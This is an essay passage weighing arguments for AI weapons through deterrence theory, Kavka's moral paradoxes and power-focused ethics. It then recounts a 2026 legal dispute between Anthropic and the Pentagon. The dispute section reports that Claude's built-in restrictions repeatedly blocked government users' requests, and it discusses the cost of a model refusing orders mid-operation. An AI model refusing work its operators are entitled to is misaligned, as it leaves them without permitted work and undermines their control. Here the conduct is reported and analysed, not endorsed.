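Schelling also argued, with Morton Halperin in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), that potential enemies share an interest in making war less likely and less violent, and that they can act on it through informal restraint as well as treaties. He did not think every improvement in weapons made a country safer. In *The Strategy of Conflict* he explained that a weapon that can hurt people but cannot destroy the other side's weapons gives its owner no reason to strike first. An AI system that could find an enemy's missile submarines would be more dangerous, because it would expose those weapons to attack and give both sides a reason to strike early.

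In his 2005 Nobel lecture, Schelling credited a taboo with much of the world's success in going sixty years without using a nuclear weapon in war. Many people had come to regard these weapons as different in kind from all others, even though a small one might do no more damage than a large conventional bomb. If he was right, a widely shared moral aversion influenced what governments dared to do, and a strategist who ignored it would have predicted their behaviour badly.

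The second premise, that being right does not replace relative power, still holds, since a just cause does not stop a missile. But moral judgements can add to a state's power. Allies are more willing to bear losses for a cause they share, and the US government needs Dutch and Japanese help to keep chipmaking tools from China. Palantir also says that the question about AI weapons is "who will build them and for what purpose", and nobody can settle the purpose by comparing arsenals.

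### Does more capability bring more leverage?

Karp and Zamiska draw on Schelling, whom they describe as writing while the United States "grappled with its military escalation" in Vietnam. That war fits awkwardly with their use of him, because the US had far greater power to hurt than North Vietnam, used a great deal of it, and did not achieve its aims.

The earlier condition for compliance, (*q* − *r*)*H* > *D*, shows how this can happen. Here *H* is the threatened harm, *q* is the chance of suffering it after refusing, *r* is the chance of suffering it even after complying, and *D* is the loss from meeting the demand. Suppose *D* is 30 for a rival, and the state making the demand acquires AI weapons that double the harm it can do.

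| Situation | *H* | *q* | *r* | Expected harm that compliance avoids | Does the rival comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new weapons | 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 40 | Yes |
| New weapons, and the rival trusts the state as much as before | 200 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 80 | Yes |
| New weapons, and the rival now expects an attack almost whatever it does | 200 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20 | No |
| New weapons, with limits on their use that the rival can see | 200 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 60 | Yes |

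Karp and Zamiska assume something like the second row, where doubling the harm doubles the leverage. In the third row, the same weapons make the state's threats fail. The limits in the last row make punishment a little less likely, but they reassure the rival enough that complying is still worthwhile. Past threats and crises do not show which row is typical, because stronger challengers succeeded less often in Sechser's data, while the side with more warheads did better in Kroenig's.

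The third premise is therefore only half of a theory of peace. A credible threat of war can keep the peace if the other side also believes that it will be left alone when it complies. Karp and Zamiska acknowledge that it would be unreasonable to credit a single weapon with the absence of great-power war since 1945, but they focus mostly on American military supremacy. If rivals believed that this supremacy endangered them however they behaved, the United States would fall into the third row.

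Supremacy may also be hard to keep. A critic in Common Dreams notes that past predictions of permanent American nuclear superiority proved to be "wishful thinking", and sees no reason to expect predictions about AI weapons to be more accurate. Karp and Zamiska could reasonably reply that this is why the work must never stop, but they would then have to give up the hope of a lead so secure that nobody challenges it.

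### Does restraint invite attack?

Ukraine offers the best evidence for the view that giving up a powerful technology weakens a state's bargaining position. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in exchange for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia invaded in 2014 and again on a far larger scale in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of the weapons, so nobody knows whether keeping them would have protected it, but most governments have probably noticed the risk of trading weapons for assurances.

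The end of the Cold War suggests the opposite. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe. Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that concessions like this persuaded Western governments because a Soviet leader planning to attack would not have made them. Nobody invaded the Soviet Union, which kept thousands of nuclear warheads. Karp might add that economic weakness and Western strength had forced Gorbachev to make these concessions. That may be true, but Western governments still would not believe him until he withdrew the tanks.

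Gorbachev gave up forces needed for a surprise attack but kept those that deterred one. Ukraine gave up its possible deterrent and got promises that nobody was bound to enforce. Restraint therefore seems safest when a state can still defend itself afterwards. Restraint reassures a rival only if the rival can see it and expects it to last.

Refusals by individual engineers do poorly on this test. The letter signed by Google's employees gave a Chinese general no good reason to feel safer, because the Pentagon could hire somebody else. Karp and Zamiska have a good case here. An engineer who wants to make war less likely might achieve more by helping to design limits that a rival can verify than by leaving the work to others.

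### May one threaten what it would be wrong to do?

A credible threat of war raises a moral problem that Karp and Zamiska discuss briefly. In *The Technological Republic (Review)*, Robbins objects that their seven-page chapter "The Winner's Fallacy" is too short to cover the questions of necessary violence and just war. Philosophers have written about these questions at length, mostly with nuclear weapons in mind.

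Suppose an enemy is 50% likely to destroy a city of 10 million people, which means 5 million expected deaths. If the threatened country sincerely intends to destroy an enemy city of the same size in return, the chance of attack falls to 1%. Expected deaths, counting both cities, are then 0.01 × 20 million, or 200,000. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would save no one and would kill another 10 million people, most of whom had done nothing wrong.

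Gregory Kavka built *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) on situations of this kind. His main argument runs as follows:

1. A terrible and unjust attack is likely unless the country intends to retaliate against innocent people.
2. A bluff would probably not work, so the intention has to be real.
3. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill innocent people and achieve nothing.
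4. When the stakes are this high, the right choice is the one that can be expected to prevent the most harm.
5. Forming the intention can be expected to prevent the most harm, so it is right to form it.
6. It can therefore be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do.

The conclusion contradicts the common belief that intending a wrong is itself wrong. Kavka explained that we usually condemn an intention because it leads to the act. But a deterrent intention has effects of its own, and the main one is to make the act unnecessary.

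Two further paradoxes follow. A fully rational and good leader could not form the intention, knowing there would be decisive reasons against carrying it out when the time came. If the intention is needed to save millions of people, such a leader would have a moral reason to become less good, perhaps by cultivating a desire for revenge.

Critics can reject the fourth step. John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez, in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), held that nobody may intend to kill innocent people whatever the consequences, and concluded that Western countries should give up their deterrent even if the Soviet Union kept its own. Others doubt the second step. An enemy that sees thousands of warheads may be deterred without knowing what their owner intends. Schelling's threats that leave something to chance also do not require anyone to intend a massacre, though they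 do expose innocent people to the risk of one.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argued that threatening to kill a population was immoral, but that states facing nuclear enemies might have no other practical way to protect themselves. "We threaten evil in order not to do it," he wrote. He thought necessity excused deterrence only provisionally, so governments that relied on it had a duty to look for an alternative.

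Many threats involving AI do not raise Kavka's problem. A government could justly carry out a threat to sink an invasion fleet with drones, and the same may be true of a threat to withhold chips. The problem does arise if a government threatens to shut down a country's power for months, because hospitals and water supplies would fail too. Threats of denial are therefore usually easier to justify than threats to punish a population.

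A good leader might install a retaliating machine to avoid forming the wicked intention in the second paradox, but would still be choosing a real risk that the machine would kill millions of people, possibly by mistake. The machine would also remove the chance that someone's conscience would prevent a wrongful retaliation after deterrence had failed.

Pope Leo XIV has a similar worry about this loss of human judgement. He devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (October 2026) that he told AI scientists to keep decisions about life, freedom and the use of force under human oversight. He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. His concern would remain even if a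 machine made fewer mistakes than a soldier, because people should still be able to say who was responsible for a death. He added that many of the right principles are already known, and that the world needs institutions, especially international ones, to apply them. Karp could agree that moral appeals are not enough by themselves, but he would rely on American arms rather than international institutions.

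Kavka's paradoxes also make it hard to separate moral questions from strategic ones. A rival that believes a leader has scruples will doubt the leader's threats to do something atrocious but trust the leader's promises more. In the formula, scruples lower both *q* and *r*, and whether they reduce the leader's leverage depends on which falls further.

### Asking who gains power

Like Karp, Pratyusha Kalluri, an AI researcher at Stanford, thinks the ethical debate about AI neglects power. Kalluri argued in *Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair, ask how it shifts power* (2020) that words such as "good" and "fair" are so broad that they can describe almost any system. A company could make a face-recognition system equally accurate for every ethnic group, call it fair, and sell it to police who use it mainly to watch one of those groups. Kalluri wanted researchers to ask whether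 a system gives more power to people who already have it, and to let the people affected by a system shape it.

Kalluri and Karp could agree that cleaning up a chatbot's language doesn't address the important questions, but they disagree about whose power matters. Karp compares states, so he sees a better American targeting system as a gain for free societies. Kalluri instead compares a system's users with the people they use it on. By that measure, the same targeting system gives armed forces more power over the people living under their drones, and a surveillance system gives a government more power over its own citizens, whichever country is ahead.

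Karp can object that a Chinese victory would leave the powerless worse off everywhere. If so, an American lead might pass Kalluri's test too, but someone would have to show this for each system. Kalluri's question also has a moral purpose, since concentrated power is often unjust. Karp and Zamiska, by contrast, want ethical debate to leave more room for the power of one group of states.

### Palantir's stake in the argument

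Palantir would gain if the US government followed the advice of Alex Karp, the company's chief executive. Karp acknowledged this in 2023, writing that Palantir had "a stake in this debate" and that its software helped with target selection and mission planning. He called the company's interests and the country's "fundamentally aligned". A reviewer in The Nation wrote in 2025 that Karp's book "transforms self-interest into national destiny". The Scholar's Stage's *Book Notes* observes that Karp's image as a philosopher also helps him sell Palantir.

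None of this affects whether the argument's conclusion follows from its four premises. But readers have to take some of the premises partly on trust, because they cannot inspect Chinese weapons laboratories or test military software, and for those premises the commercial interest matters. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the United States urgently needs more AI weapons. If Karp would certainly say so when it was true, and would be 90% likely to say so when it was false, hearing him say it should raise the reader's estimate only to about 53%, so the reader needs evidence from someone with less to gain.

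The same caution applies to AI companies that ask for restraint. Chip controls would handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and a reputation for safety may help the company win customers.

Much of the criticism of Palantir's summary concerned matters other than its argument about AI weapons. DW reports that critics called the summary evidence of "techno-fascism". Drezner, in *Another Bizarre Corporate Manifesto Released Into the Wild*, found some of its points "perfectly anodyne" when read without any context. The points on Germany's and Japan's armed forces, religion and "regressive" cultures have little to do with whether AI weapons deter, so the argument about AI has to be judged separately.

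### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the administration's name for the Pentagon) tested the claim that ethical limits weaken the side that accepts them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology from an appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told his department to require AI suppliers to permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 27 February to agree. Anthropic refused a day before the deadline.

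On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, with opposite results.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 27 August | Federal district court, Northern California | For Anthropic |
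| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington, DC | For the government, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin called the government's conduct "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her ruling let the Pentagon choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). The Pentagon could not order other federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, or bar military contractors from unrelated business with the company.

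The Washington case concerned a separate decision under a 2018 law on supply chain security. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude was a risk. Restrictions built into the models had more than once blocked government users' requests, and the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation. The judges also found that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not to punish Anthropic for supporting regulation.

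On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree.

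Hegseth's ultimatum was a compellent threat with a clear demand and a deadline. It was credible, and he carried it out within a week, but it still failed because Anthropic evidently preferred the punishment to the concession.

Anthropic's ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans could hardly have reduced US leverage over China by much, since watching Americans does not threaten Beijing. The ban on autonomous warfare might have reduced it if Claude was much better at such warfare than any available alternative. But the department could have used Claude for permitted work and bought another model for the rest.

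Suppose the government has 100 tasks, and Claude produces a value of 1 on each, while the next best model produces 0.9. If Anthropic's terms rule out five tasks, the government can use the other model for those five and get 95 + 4.5 = 99.5. If it removes Claude, it gets 90. In this example, the limits reduce the total value by 0.5, while the government's attempt to get rid of them reduces it by 10.

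The department's best answer is that it could not plan around the limits. A model that refuses an order in the middle of an operation may do far more damage than one that officers know in advance not to use. In the example, removing Claude makes sense if the department expects to lose more than 9.5 from such surprises. The refusals the court described make this worry reasonable, though the public record does not show how serious they were. The record also contains no sign that any rival acted more boldly because of Anthropic's terms.

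The government has not rejected all limits. If Bessent described the November understanding with China correctly, the Trump administration agreed that AI should not take major military actions autonomously, so the dispute was largely about who sets the limits. The majority in Washington held that the president and the secretary of war "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". This fits Karp and Zamiska's example of the Marine's rifle. There is also a democratic case for it, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company.

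But punishing a supplier for the limits it sets could weaken the country in ways that Karp and Zamiska would not want. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. For example, a company that expected to earn $20 million from a military contract, but to lose $100 million if the government later blacklisted it, would turn down the contract if it thought the chance of blacklisting was above one in five. Some of the engineers the Pentagon most wants could then refuse its work for purely commercial reasons.

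It could also make American promises harder to believe. Patell and Guest suggested that AI models which refuse to help trample other states might reassure a rival. Chinese officials could discount that safeguard if they had seen the US government drop a supplier partly because its models sometimes refused.
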